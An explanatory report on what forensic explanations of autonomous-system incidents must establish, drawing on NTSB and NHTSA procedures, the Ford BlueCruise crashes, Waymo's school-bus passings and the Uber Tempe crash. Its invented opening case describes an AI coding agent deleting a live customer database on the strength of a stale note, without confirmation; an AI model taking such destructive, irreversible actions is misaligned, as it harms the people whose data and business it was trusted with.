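# What forensic explanations of autonomous system incidents need to establish

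## What is a forensic explanation, and who asks for one?

A forensic explanation is an account, given after an incident and open to challenge, of what happened, what caused it, and what follows for responsibility or prevention. Accident investigators, courts and regulators have long asked for such accounts of plane crashes, car crashes and factory accidents. Autonomous systems complicate the work because software selected some or all of the actions that led to the harm. The system may be a self-driving car or an AI agent, which is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by using tools such as browsers, databases and code.

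In an invented case, a retailer runs a coding agent on its own servers and asks it to free up storage. The agent reads a year-old text file in which a contractor described one database as an unused copy. The retailer has since moved its live customer records into that database, and nobody corrected the file. The agent deletes the database. The newest backup is nine days old, so all orders since then are lost.

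A safety board would ask what would stop this from happening again, at this retailer or any other. A court hearing the retailer's claim against the agent's vendor would ask whether the vendor's conduct, or a defect in its product, caused this loss. A regulator would ask whether someone broke a rule or the product has a defect that puts other customers at risk. Their answers can differ without contradicting each other. The board might focus on the agent's ability to delete a database without confirmation, though no law required it. The court might still find for the vendor because the retailer had switched off the confirmation step. A data-protection authority might fault the retailer for its backups, whatever the agent did.

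### The board, the court and the regulator

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is the usual model of a safety board. Under its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the NTSB determines one or more "probable causes" and issues safety recommendations, but does not determine anyone's rights, liability or blame. The recommendations are not binding, and the self-driving safety specialist Phil Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that many of those on highly automated vehicles have not received a satisfactory response.

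The NTSB's power to gather evidence is much greater than its power to act on it. Its investigators may enter property, take possession of wreckage and subpoena testimony, records and personal electronic devices. The NTSB alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence or extracts data from it. It can also name companies whose products were involved as "parties". Parties lend technical staff and may propose findings. Their representatives may not hold legal positions or act for claimants or insurers, and the statement that parties sign forbids them to withhold relevant information.

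The Board's general, aviation and highway rules specify no standard of proof. In *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) distinguish finding a probable cause from proving a crime beyond reasonable doubt. A board can therefore name a cause it thinks likely and worth fixing even if some doubt remains. This process wouldn't help the retailer, because the NTSB covers transport. Whoever investigated the lost database would depend on the records the companies chose to share, unless a court or regulator compelled them to share more.

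A civil court decides for or against a particular defendant and often awards damages. The two sides collect most of the evidence themselves through discovery, in which each can demand documents, written answers and sworn testimony from the other. The court can enforce these demands, and each side can also subpoena outsiders. In most US civil cases, the claimant has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. Courts also apply the law's own tests of causation, including whether the harm was foreseeable.

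A claimant suing for damages after a crash can use the factual reports of National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigators, but not the Board's conclusions about the cause. The U.S. Code bars anyone from using any part of a Board report, as evidence or otherwise, in a civil action for damages over a matter the report mentions. *Testimony of Board Employees* (2014), in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies this bar to the report containing the Board's own determinations, including probable cause, and leaves the investigators' factual reports admissible. Board staff may testify to facts they gathered, but only by deposition or in writing, and they may not offer opinions, so litigants have to find expert witnesses elsewhere. These restrictions are meant to keep the Board out of lawsuits and prevent it from having undue influence on them.

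Lawyers still dispute which parts of an NTSB report are fact and which are analysis. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech. Co.*, a federal court struck out a Board report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*. The other side had argued that factual information from an NTSB investigation is admissible. As a result, a jury may never hear a thorough public analysis of why a crash happened, and the claimant has to pay experts to rebuild the causal argument from the underlying facts.

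The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates US road vehicles. Its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* describes separate processes for the agency's two main questions. To learn whether a manufacturer broke a rule, the agency buys vehicles from dealers and tests them against federal safety standards. To learn whether a defect exists, it looks for patterns in complaints, crash reports and other data, and an investigation may end in a recall. It aims to finish a preliminary evaluation within eight months and a full engineering analysis within 18. Under the U.S. Code, its officers may copy records, enter factories and places that hold a crashed vehicle, and impound the vehicle for up to 72 hours. The agency can also issue subpoenas and demand answers under oath.

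NHTSA has an unusual burden of proof. In an enforcement bulletin that covers software and fully self-driving vehicles, NHTSA (2016) said it can find a defect without any engineering explanation or root cause. A "significant number of failures" in normal operation is enough, where "significant" means more than trivial and normal operation includes misuse that the manufacturer could have foreseen. If the agency knows the root cause of a software hazard, it can find a defect before any failures occur. It must also show that the defect poses an unreasonable risk, which generally means that the defect is likely to lead to a non-negligible number of crashes, injuries or deaths in the future.

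A manufacturer can contest all this in court, and sometimes wins. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 1987), the government argued that the rear wheels of about a million 1980 cars tended to lock too early under braking. Proof of more than a trivial number of failures due to a defect would have shifted the burden to General Motors. But Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson reasoned that a skid is not in itself a failure of the car, because wheels can lock when every brake component works as intended and the driver has braked too hard for the road. He dismissed the defect claims, and the government lost again in *United States v. General Motors Corporation. (Two Cases)* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, 1988). Similarly, every component of the retailer's agent may have worked as its designers intended, and someone still has to decide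 whether deleting a database on the basis of an old note counts as a failure.

Two of these inquiries can examine the same conduct. NHTSA investigated Waymo robotaxis that drove past school buses picking up or dropping off children, and a recall followed in December 2025. Koopman says the recall did not fully solve the problem. The NTSB then opened its own investigation, and its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* still listed an Austin case from January 2026 as ongoing in April. Koopman argues that the second inquiry helps other companies, which can learn from published recommendations, whereas Waymo could keep the lessons of a purely internal fix to itself.

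### Explanations with other purposes

Most research on explaining autonomous systems has focused on other audiences. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024), in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, found two main approaches in the literature on vehicles. User-centric explanations present a driving decision to the public in simple language or pictures, largely to support understanding and trust. Technical-centric explanations describe algorithms and sensor data in detail so that experts can adjust and improve the model.

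Each has its own measure of success, and a forensic explanation could fail by either. One study in their review tested which explanations people understood best, and found that explanations of why the vehicle had not done something else helped most. That is useful for design, but a passenger can fully understand a false explanation and be reassured by it. An engineer can stop once the fault no longer appears. The vendor in the invented case might add a confirmation step that nobody can switch off, release the update and never learn why the agent relied on the note. That may be sensible maintenance, but it would not satisfy a court, where the audience includes people who stand to gain from proving the explanation wrong.

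### What was in control

In a vehicle incident, an early question is how much of the driving the system was doing. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
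| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road, ready to intervene at any time |
| 3 | Performs the whole driving task within set conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Performs the whole task within set conditions, and brings the car to a safe state without help | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Performs the whole task wherever a person could drive | Nothing |

Level 2 is partial automation. Systems at Levels 3 to 5 are called automated driving systems, as they are by Fernández Llorca and colleagues. The difference matters after a crash because a driver using partial automation had a duty to watch the road throughout, so an explanation has to cover the driver's attention as well as the software, whereas at Level 4 there may have been nobody in the driver's seat.

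An automation level describes the feature in use, not the whole car. The same car may be at Level 0 on one street and Level 2 on the next, so investigators need to establish from evidence which feature was active in the last seconds before an incident. Test vehicles are even harder to classify. The car that struck a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 was running an automated driving system still under development, with a safety driver on board, and the NTSB examined both the company's oversight of that driver and the limits of the system.

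AI agents have no equally well-established scale, and an investigator does better to start with their parts. The model takes in text and produces text. The scaffolding is the code that builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and passes the results back. The tools let the agent act on the world, and its permissions determine which files, accounts and databases those tools can reach. The parts also include the material the agent encounters while working, such as web pages, emails or a contractor's old note.

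A run is a loop through these parts. The scaffolding assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever has happened so far. The model replies, often after writing out reasoning, called its chain of thought. If the reply contains a tool call, the scaffolding runs the tool and adds the result to the next prompt. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or something stops the run. The trace is the time-ordered record of the inputs, outputs and tool calls.

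In the invented case, the model only produced a line of text, and the scaffolding executed it with credentials that the retailer had granted. One company may have trained the model, another written the scaffolding and a third set the permissions. "The agent deleted the database" is a fair summary of the event, but it leaves out most of what an investigator needs to know.

### Three meanings of attribution

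People who work on such incidents use "attribution" to mean three things. Feature attribution scores how much each part of a model's input contributed to its output. It might give a high score to the contractor's words about an unused copy. Failure attribution identifies the agent and the step in a trace that made a task fail. That could be the step where the agent opened the file, or the later one where it ordered the deletion without checking whether anyone was still using the database. Lawyers and regulators use "attribution" to mean holding a person or company responsible for an incident.

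These meanings are easy to confuse. A high score for the contractor's words shows how a model processed one input, but it does not establish that the database would have survived without them. Identifying the right step does not settle whether the vendor should have blocked unconfirmed deletions, whether the retailer should have granted narrower permissions, or whether the contractor owed anyone an accurate note.

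### Four tests

Inquirers need different amounts of explanation. NHTSA can find a defect from a count of failures, without explaining what caused any single crash. An explanation of one incident must establish more, and four tests distinguish a reliable explanation from one that is only plausible.

1. It gives an accurate sequence of events. For the retailer this runs from the day the contractor wrote the note, through the move of the live records, to what the agent read and the exact command that the scaffolding ran.
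2. It rests on a supported counterfactual, which is a claim about what would have happened had something been different. "Without the note, the agent would have left the database alone" is plausible, but the agent might have deleted it anyway because of its name. When several changes would each have saved the data, formal theories of causation offer ways to decide which of the factors count as causes.
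3. It links the cause to a duty or a design choice. A court needs the duty. A safety board, which assigns no blame, can work with the design choice, because it has to address its recommendation to somebody who is able to change something.
4. It relies on evidence that others can check, including people with an interest in a different answer. Vehicle data often cause trouble on this point: as Fernández Llorca and colleagues note, investigators may need the manufacturer's help to obtain them and special software to read them. In the invented case, the only full trace may sit on the servers of the vendor that the retailer is suing.

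## What does a crash investigator have to establish?

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es ran into stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, eight days apart. Both cars were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation system, and neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered away. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026, HIR-26-02) covers both crashes.

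The first happened in San Antonio, Texas, at 9:48 p.m. on February 24, when a Ford hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the center lane of Interstate 10. The Honda's driver died. The second happened in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. According to the police, a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A Ford traveling at 72 mph hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of both stopped cars died.

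The NTSB first ruled out some possible causes. Both Ford drivers held valid licenses, neither Ford had a mechanical defect before its crash, and the weather was clear and dry. The NTSB also ruled out intoxication of the San Antonio driver, but on weaker evidence. A police officer checked him at the scene and found no signs, but Texas does not automatically require a toxicology test after a fatal crash. The NTSB still had to establish whether BlueCruise was on, what its sensors had detected, what the drivers were doing, and whether a lower speed or earlier braking would have changed the outcome.

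### The last two seconds in Philadelphia

Each Ford had several recorders. The airbag control module, which contains the event data recorder, saved five seconds of speed, pedal and steering data. The driver monitoring module saved five seconds of data on where the driver was looking, plus one photograph. The BlueCruise module saved only the last two seconds before impact, but its data was the most useful. It recorded what the radar and camera detected five times a second and saved a small forward-facing image every second. Ford also received some data wirelessly during the trips.

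Police could read the airbag modules themselves. Ford had to retrieve and decrypt the data from the other modules, and it needed a special tool from the supplier of the driver monitoring system. The NTSB said that without that help, neither its investigators nor the police could even have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

The table gives the BlueCruise module's log of the vehicle ahead in the Philadelphia crash. The last column, which is not from that log, is the distance to the Elantra calculated from the Ford's logged speeds.

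| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Vehicle logged ahead | Calculated distance to the Elantra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 71.1 | Moving, 233 ft ahead, 15 ft to the right | 209 ft |
| 1.8 | 71.0 | Moving, 233 ft ahead, 16 ft to the right | 188 ft |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | 70.7 to 71.5 | None | 167 ft, falling to 63 ft |
| 0.4 | 71.7 | Stationary, 49 ft ahead, 1.5 ft to the left | 42 ft |
| 0.2 | 72.0 | Stationary, 26 ft ahead, 2.4 ft to the left | 21 ft |
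| 0 | 72.3 | Stationary, at the front of the car | 0 ft |

The module also logged a confidence score from 0 to 5 for each detection. Automatic emergency braking required a score of 5, and the score was 0 throughout.

The vehicle logged at 2.0 and 1.8 seconds cannot have been the Elantra. It was moving, whereas the Elantra's recorder shows that the Elantra was stopped with its engine idling for the last five seconds. It was also 24 feet farther away and 15 feet to the right, which in 11-foot lanes puts it in the center lane, just beyond the Elantra. State police had reported a separate crash at the same place, in which the driver of a Hyundai Genesis swerved out of the left lane to avoid stopped vehicles, lost control and hit the barriers. The Genesis's tire marks curved from the center lane back toward the left and led to a barrier. They also crossed places where vehicles from the Ford's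 crash came to rest, which fits the Genesis having gone through first. The log gave only the moving vehicle's position, but with the police report and the tire marks, the NTSB concluded that it was likely the Genesis.

The log also allows a rough estimate of the Genesis's speed. At 2.0 seconds, the logged time until the Ford would reach the Genesis was 7.3 seconds. Closing a gap of 233 feet in that time takes a speed difference of about 22 mph, so the Genesis was doing about 49 mph, which agrees with the NTSB's figure. One reason for caution is that the logged distance is the same in both rows, although a gap closing at 22 mph should have shrunk by about six feet between them.

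For the next second the log shows no vehicle, although the Elantra was straight ahead and getting closer. The module's image from one second before impact shows a car about 100 feet away, with what looks like a person beside it. The same rows give the vehicle type as "moving", which is the default value when the system has detected nothing. Someone reading the data without the explanatory note could easily mistake it for an observation.

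At 0.4 seconds, the log shows a stationary vehicle about where the Elantra was. The logged distance is seven feet too long, which is unsurprising because the Ford traveled 21 feet between samples. The forward camera had registered no threat, so the NTSB thinks the radar most likely detected the vehicle. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well but can mistake an overpass or bridge support for an obstacle, so manufacturers may delay or prevent emergency braking when radar is the only evidence of a stationary vehicle.

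The detection came too late for the confidence threshold to be the main problem. If the car had started braking at 49 feet and reached full braking force 0.2 seconds later, it would still have hit the Elantra at about 66 mph. The more important failure is that the system detected nothing in the second before that detection.

A design choice partly explains the car's behavior. Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles above 65 mph, because false detections at long range could cause sudden braking in traffic. The owner's manual did not mention this. Emergency braking had no such cutoff, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake at highway speed in conditions like these.

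### What the log showed and what was true

Two seconds of data were not enough to show when the Genesis changed lanes. The timing matters because the Genesis may have hidden the stopped Elantra from the Ford's driver until shortly before the crash, which investigators call a "cut-out" scenario. The road allowed a clear view of at least 524 feet, or about five seconds at 71 mph, and the Genesis was already out of the way 2.0 seconds before the crash. The driver therefore had between two and five seconds to see the Elantra. A simulator study that the NTSB cites found average response times of 1.5 to 2 seconds, depending on how long drivers had looked away, so two seconds would have left almost no time to act.

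The Board nevertheless found that she had "adequate opportunity" to identify the hazard and begin an evasive maneuver, arguing that the swerving Genesis and the Elantra's rear lights were both warnings. The Ford's images were too coarse to confirm that the lights were on, though a passing driver reported hazard lights. The finding seems well supported for an attentive driver at 45 mph, but less so for one at 71 mph.

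The system requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, but the module does not record whether the car gave it, so nobody knows if the driver saw or heard anything. This makes no difference here because a warning that late was useless, but in another crash, whether the car gave the warning could determine whether the driver was at fault.

Even correct entries can mislead. The Elantra's recorder showed its driver's seat belt as latched. But the physical evidence indicated that he was getting out of the car when the Ford hit it, and police photographs suggest that the belt was buckled across an empty seat. The Ford's automatic emergency call gave the crash speed as 64 mph, while the airbag module recorded 72.4 mph. The NTSB suggests the emergency call system may have captured the lower speed just after impact.

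The most serious discrepancy concerns whether the Ford's driver was paying attention. Throughout the last five seconds, the monitoring module placed her gaze on the windshield and classified her as attentive, with high confidence. Its photograph from two seconds before impact shows her sitting upright with both eyes open, her left hand holding the edge of a dark object that resembles a phone. Phone records rule out a call or text at that moment but do not cover other apps. Police could not download the phone's data, and the NTSB never obtained the phone.

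Investigators therefore tested the system at a Ford facility in November 2024. They seated a man in another 2022 Mach-E, matched his position to the photograph, and asked him to look at a series of markers and at a phone on top of the steering wheel. When he looked at the top of the wheel without a phone there, the system correctly placed his gaze on the instruments. When he looked at the phone, held upright or sideways, it placed his gaze on the windshield. The camera sits on the steering column and points at the driver's face, so an object between the wheel and the windshield is out of its view.

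The test had only one subject, who was three inches taller than the driver. It was a modest form of replay, a method researchers also attempt with AI agents. It showed that the driver could have used a phone without getting an alert, and the NTSB limited its finding to that. Whether she did use one has to be inferred separately from the photograph, her lack of any reaction, and an alert for looking away that she received 26 seconds before the crash. "Attentive" in this log meant only that the system had estimated the direction of her gaze and classified it as acceptable.

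The car could not detect that she was drunk. A hospital sample taken about three and a half hours after the crash contained 0.126 grams of alcohol per deciliter of serum. The NTSB divided this by 1.2 to convert it to a blood level, then added back 0.01 to 0.025 grams for each hour since the crash. This gives 0.14 to 0.19 at the time of the crash, roughly twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. A second sample measured 0.078, but nobody had documented when it was taken, so it was of little use.

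The Ford also had Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, which reads the speed limit and holds the car to that limit plus a margin of up to 20 mph. No recorder saves whether the feature is on or which limit it has read. The NTSB inferred that it was off because, with a 45 mph limit, it would have capped the speed at 65, and the car was going faster. But the Ford's map still had the old limit of 55. If the camera had missed the work zone signs, the cap would have been 75, and the feature could have been on. The NTSB reasoned, plausibly, that the signs were clearly visible and that the camera's reading overrides the map, but nothing in the record confirms that the camera read the signs.

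### A blank record in San Antonio

In San Antonio, the BlueCruise module saved nothing about the crash, so there is no record of whether the radar or camera ever detected the Honda. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power was the reason, but police video shows the car's hazard lights flashing afterward, and the NTSB could not determine why the data was missing. The airbag module showed that automatic emergency braking was enabled and that the car never requested it. Because the module recorded these separately, investigators could rule out that the driver had switched the feature off.

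The investigators knew more about where the driver was looking. In the last five seconds he looked at the central display for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the display for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the display for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. That is four seconds on the display and one on the road, although one passage of the NTSB's report puts the total time on the road at no more than 0.4 seconds. He told police that he was following directions to a charging station.

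The module classified this driver, too, as "attentive", with medium to high confidence. The system issued an alert only after five continuous seconds of looking away, and a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarted the count. Data that Ford received wirelessly show two earlier alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Each meant he had looked away for at least five seconds and possibly eight. Adding the four seconds at the end, the NTSB calculated that his eyes were off the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

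Because the module was blank, the Board had to use other evidence to decide whether this was a cut-out. A woman driving ahead of the Ford had changed lanes quickly to avoid the Honda, then saw the crash in her mirror, by her estimate 5 to 15 seconds later. The road was straight enough for her to see clearly behind her for at least 11 seconds, and the Ford's driver mentioned no other vehicle. The NTSB concluded that she had not been directly in front of him and that he had had time to see the Honda, which was stopped on a lit road with a clear view of 1,300 feet. The conclusion is reasonable, but it depends heavily on one witness's estimate of the interval.

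The Honda was too old for investigators to download its crash data. In a laboratory, they found that the filament in one rear bulb had stretched, which happens when a hot filament is jolted. The bulb was therefore lit at impact, as either a brake light or a parking light. The reason the Honda had stopped remains unknown, though its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the legal limit, which may have contributed.

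### Would a lower speed or earlier braking have helped?

The NTSB found that if the Philadelphia Ford had been going 45 mph instead of 72, its safety systems would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash. It based this on tests by three safety organizations, in which the Mach-E had done well. Two of them tested automatic braking for a stopped car only up to 25 mph, and the third tested it up to about 50. Only one organization's braking tests therefore covered 45 mph, and none covered 72. The finding assumes that good results in those tests carry over to a dark curve in a work zone. The design of the cruise control also gives the finding some support, because its rule against slowing for stationary vehicles would not have applied at 45 mph.

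A lower speed would also have given the driver more time. The NTSB correctly calculated that a clear view of 524 feet lasts 7.9 seconds at 45 mph, but the calculation leaves out the Genesis and holds everything else in the scene fixed. The first 45 mph sign stood almost a mile before the crash site. If the Ford had slowed down there, it would have arrived about half a minute later, when the Genesis would have been gone and the people on the road might have moved. The Board's comparison is a fair way to judge how dangerous the speed was, but it does not predict what would have happened that night.

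In its San Antonio investigation, the NTSB considered a new federal standard for automatic emergency braking, which most new vehicles must meet by September 2029. Cars will have to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the brakes only have to activate. The Board assumed that a car able to stop in time from 62 mph would start braking at the same distance from the stationary vehicle when traveling at 74 mph. It also assumed a deceleration of 1 g and 0.2 seconds for the brakes to reach full force.

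If the car loses no speed during those 0.2 seconds, the distance it needs from 62 mph (90.9 feet per second) is:

0.2 × 90.9 + 90.9² ÷ (2 × 32.2) ≈ 147 feet

The NTSB gives 146. At 74 mph (108.5 feet per second), the car uses up 22 of those 146 feet before full braking begins, which leaves about 124. Its speed at impact is then:

√(108.5² − 2 × 32.2 × 124) ≈ 62 feet per second, or about 42 mph

The NTSB says about 39 mph. If the braking force builds up steadily during the 0.2 seconds, the speed for the same 146 feet is about 38 mph, so the published figure is within the range that reasonable methods produce. The difference hardly affects the argument, because the Board cites a study of rear-end collisions that put the risk of serious or fatal injury at about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

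A much bigger assumption is that the system recognizes the stopped vehicle at 146 feet. In Philadelphia, the Ford was that far from the Elantra 1.4 seconds before impact, and the Ford's log showed no vehicle at that point. The standard also doesn't specify how much the brakes must slow the car above 62 mph, and the NTSB itself calls the potential benefit speculative.

The Board makes a much stronger claim about a future car that meets the new standard than about the Ford in the crash. If such a car approached the Elantra at 45 mph, it would have to avoid the collision entirely, which would have prevented both deaths.

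### Probable causes and recommendations

In San Antonio, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the driver's "failure to respond to the stationary vehicle ahead". It thought the navigation system had probably distracted him, and traced the distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise. Contributing factors were the Ford's inability to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane. In Philadelphia, the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol impairment, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, likely from her phone. Her speed contributed, as did Ford's "inadequate integration" of its speed management with BlueCruise. That last criticism holds whether or not the speed feature was on, because BlueCruise allowed 72 mph in a 45 mph zone either way.

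The inability to detect a stationary vehicle is listed as a contributing factor only for the San Antonio crash, although the Philadelphia car also failed to detect one in time. Choosing which conditions to list is partly a judgment about what deserves attention.

The NTSB recommended that Ford make its monitoring system count repeated short glances away from the road and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone. It also asked that BlueCruise work only when emergency braking is on, and that it have sensible limits on speeding. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on partial automation in general.

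### What recorders have to save

US law does not require a car to have an event data recorder, although NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of model-year 2021 passenger vehicles have one. If a car has a recorder, a regulation known as Part 563 specifies what it must save. The list in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) includes the driver's seat belt status and airbag timing. The NTSB says the rule still does not require data on automation or collision avoidance. Some manufacturers record such data anyway, according to an NHTSA study of crash recorders, and nearly everything the NTSB learned about BlueCruise came from data that Ford had chosen to save.

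The European Union requires more. The NTSB reads the EU rules as requiring recorders to save the state and activation of all safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. This requirement has applied to new models since July 2022 and to all new passenger cars since July 2024. The rules cover the functions that make up partial automation, such as adaptive cruise control and automatic steering, though they do not use that term.

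The NTSB had been asking for something similar since 2017, after it investigated a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, involving a Tesla under partial automation. It recommended that the Department of Transportation define the data investigators need, and that NHTSA use that definition as a benchmark for new vehicles. It also recommended a standard format for the data and reports of crashes and of miles driven with automation on. In 2020 it classified the response to all three recommendations as unacceptable. NHTSA began requiring crash reports in 2021, which met part of the request, but those reports have gaps. NHTSA also planned to consider adding automation data to Part 563, then dropped the plan in 2025. In March 2026 the NTSB closed the recommendations as unacceptable and superseded.

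Their replacement would have NHTSA require records of whether a partial automation system was available, when it engaged or refused to, what alerts it gave and what faults it had. If investigators can read the data themselves, they would not need the manufacturer's cooperation to establish whether the system was on. But the minimum list does not include what the sensors detected. Without that data, nobody could have placed the Genesis in the center lane or known that the Ford registered the Elantra only at 0.4 seconds. NHTSA could still require it, since the list is only a minimum.

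NHTSA has been more willing to lengthen the recording. NHTSA (2024) raised the requirement from five seconds of data before a crash, sampled twice a second, to 20 seconds, sampled ten times a second. The longer recording would show speed and braking in more detail. It would not have shown when the Genesis changed lanes, because the rule does not cover detections of other vehicles. Two industry bodies and the carmaker FCA US petitioned the agency to reconsider, and NHTSA (2025) proposed delaying the compliance date from September 2027 to September 2028, with a phase-in.

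On April 14, 2026, the NTSB (2026) sent NHTSA the new recommendations, including the one to amend Part 563, and asked for a reply within 90 days. About five weeks later, NHTSA amended Part 563 in *Event Data Recorders* (2026), which confirmed the delay and gave manufacturers four years from September 2028 to phase in the longer recordings.

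## How far back from the event must an explanation go?

On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. The bus was picking up students across the road, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), three other cars then passed the bus. The robotaxi's software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent, a worker who advises driverless cars remotely. A fourth car passed. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed, and there was no crash.

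Investigators struggled to find out what had happened in the BlueCruise crashes. In Austin, video shows most of the sequence, and the harder problem is deciding how much of what came before it to include in the explanation.

### From the answer back to the company

The latest candidate cause is the agent's answer, which was wrong. A "Yes" would presumably have kept the car where it was.

The question may have contributed to the mistake because it asked two things at once. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. Asking about the bus and the signals separately might have exposed the error. The NTSB has not said whether the agent could answer "I can't tell".

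The explanation should also cover how much weight the software gave to the reply. The car had stopped before it sent the question, and a one-word answer was enough to start it moving again. Waymo said in 2024 that its software does not rely solely on what remote agents tell it and stays in control of the vehicle at all times. If that was still true in January, either the software had too little confidence in its detection of the lights and stop arms to override the agent, or its designers had given its own observations too little weight. Investigators would need the car's logs to tell which.

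What the agent saw and how the agent was trained also matter. Waymo's agents can watch live video from a car's cameras, but the NTSB has not published what this agent saw, or for how long. Flashing lights can look dark at a glance, although the stop arms should still have been visible. Senator Edward J. Markey's office examined the use of remote agents at seven companies in *Remote Backseat Operators* (2026) and described the industry's safety practices as a patchwork. That is a good reason to look into training, but it is not evidence about this agent.

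Waymo had also changed its software two months earlier because its cars kept passing school buses. It explained the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software could treat a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make it drive on.

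Waymo dates the first known case to September 22. Its engineers found the problem in October, a company committee approved a fix on October 30, and every affected car had it by November 17. On December 2, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall the software on 3,067 vehicles, after reviewing data that included how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

Waymo's account of the defect does not involve a remote agent, so the fix could have worked as intended and still not have prevented the January incident. Waymo also said the behavior appeared only with the August release, but Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations by Waymo cars since May 2025. If any of those happened before August, they had some other cause.

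NHTSA is now investigating whether the fix was adequate. On November 9, 2026, it opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles and said that most of the incidents had occurred after the company finished installing the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). This is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation can lead to a citation only if someone records it. Koopman points out that most of the early reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras.

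The earliest candidates are the company's decisions about when and where to run the software. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating during pickup and drop-off hours. On November 24, 2025, Topka asked the company on NHTSA's behalf whether it had done so or planned to (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo refused the district's request. It believed its updated cars handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he argues that Waymo should have treated stopped school buses as outside the conditions its cars could handle, and kept away from them until it had proved the problem was solved.

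Of the possible changes, agreeing to the district's request is the most certain to have prevented the January incident, because the car would not have been on the road at 7:55 on a school morning. But it explains the least about why the car drove on after stopping.

### Why the press reported "human error"

On March 5, the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran a story headlined *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The headline was wrong, because the NTSB had released only preliminary facts two days earlier, marked as subject to change. The article itself says the agency has yet to determine the probable cause.

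The mistake is understandable because a preliminary report lists events in order without naming causes, so a journalist who wants a cause will tend to pick the last thing a person did wrong. A journalist can also easily imagine the agent giving a different answer, but judging how the software weighed that answer, or how Waymo trained the agent, takes documents that only the company and investigators have. The agent did make an error, but so did the five human drivers who passed the same bus without a remote agent misleading them.

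In the Reuters report *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, Shepardson (2026) makes a subtler mistake by writing that the passing cars "prompted" the robotaxi to request help. The NTSB said only that the cars passed before the software sent its question. The cars may have prompted the question, since moving traffic could have lowered the software's confidence that it had to wait.

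The NTSB opened its inquiry on January 23, after Austin had documented 23 incidents. Waymo and the school district are both parties to it. The agency later added an incident from March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). As of early December 2026, the NTSB had not announced a probable cause. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would arrive in January 2027 at the earliest.

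### From the operator to the company in Tempe

The NTSB's investigation of the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a guide to how far back the Board may go. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) gives the basic facts. A test car was driving itself at 45 mph at night when a woman pushing a bicycle began to cross the road ahead, where there was no crosswalk. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, or about 370 feet away at that speed, but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what Uber had designed its braking to handle, and the design left such emergencies to the human operator. The operator had been looking down toward her phone, and looked up about one second before the car hit and killed the pedestrian.

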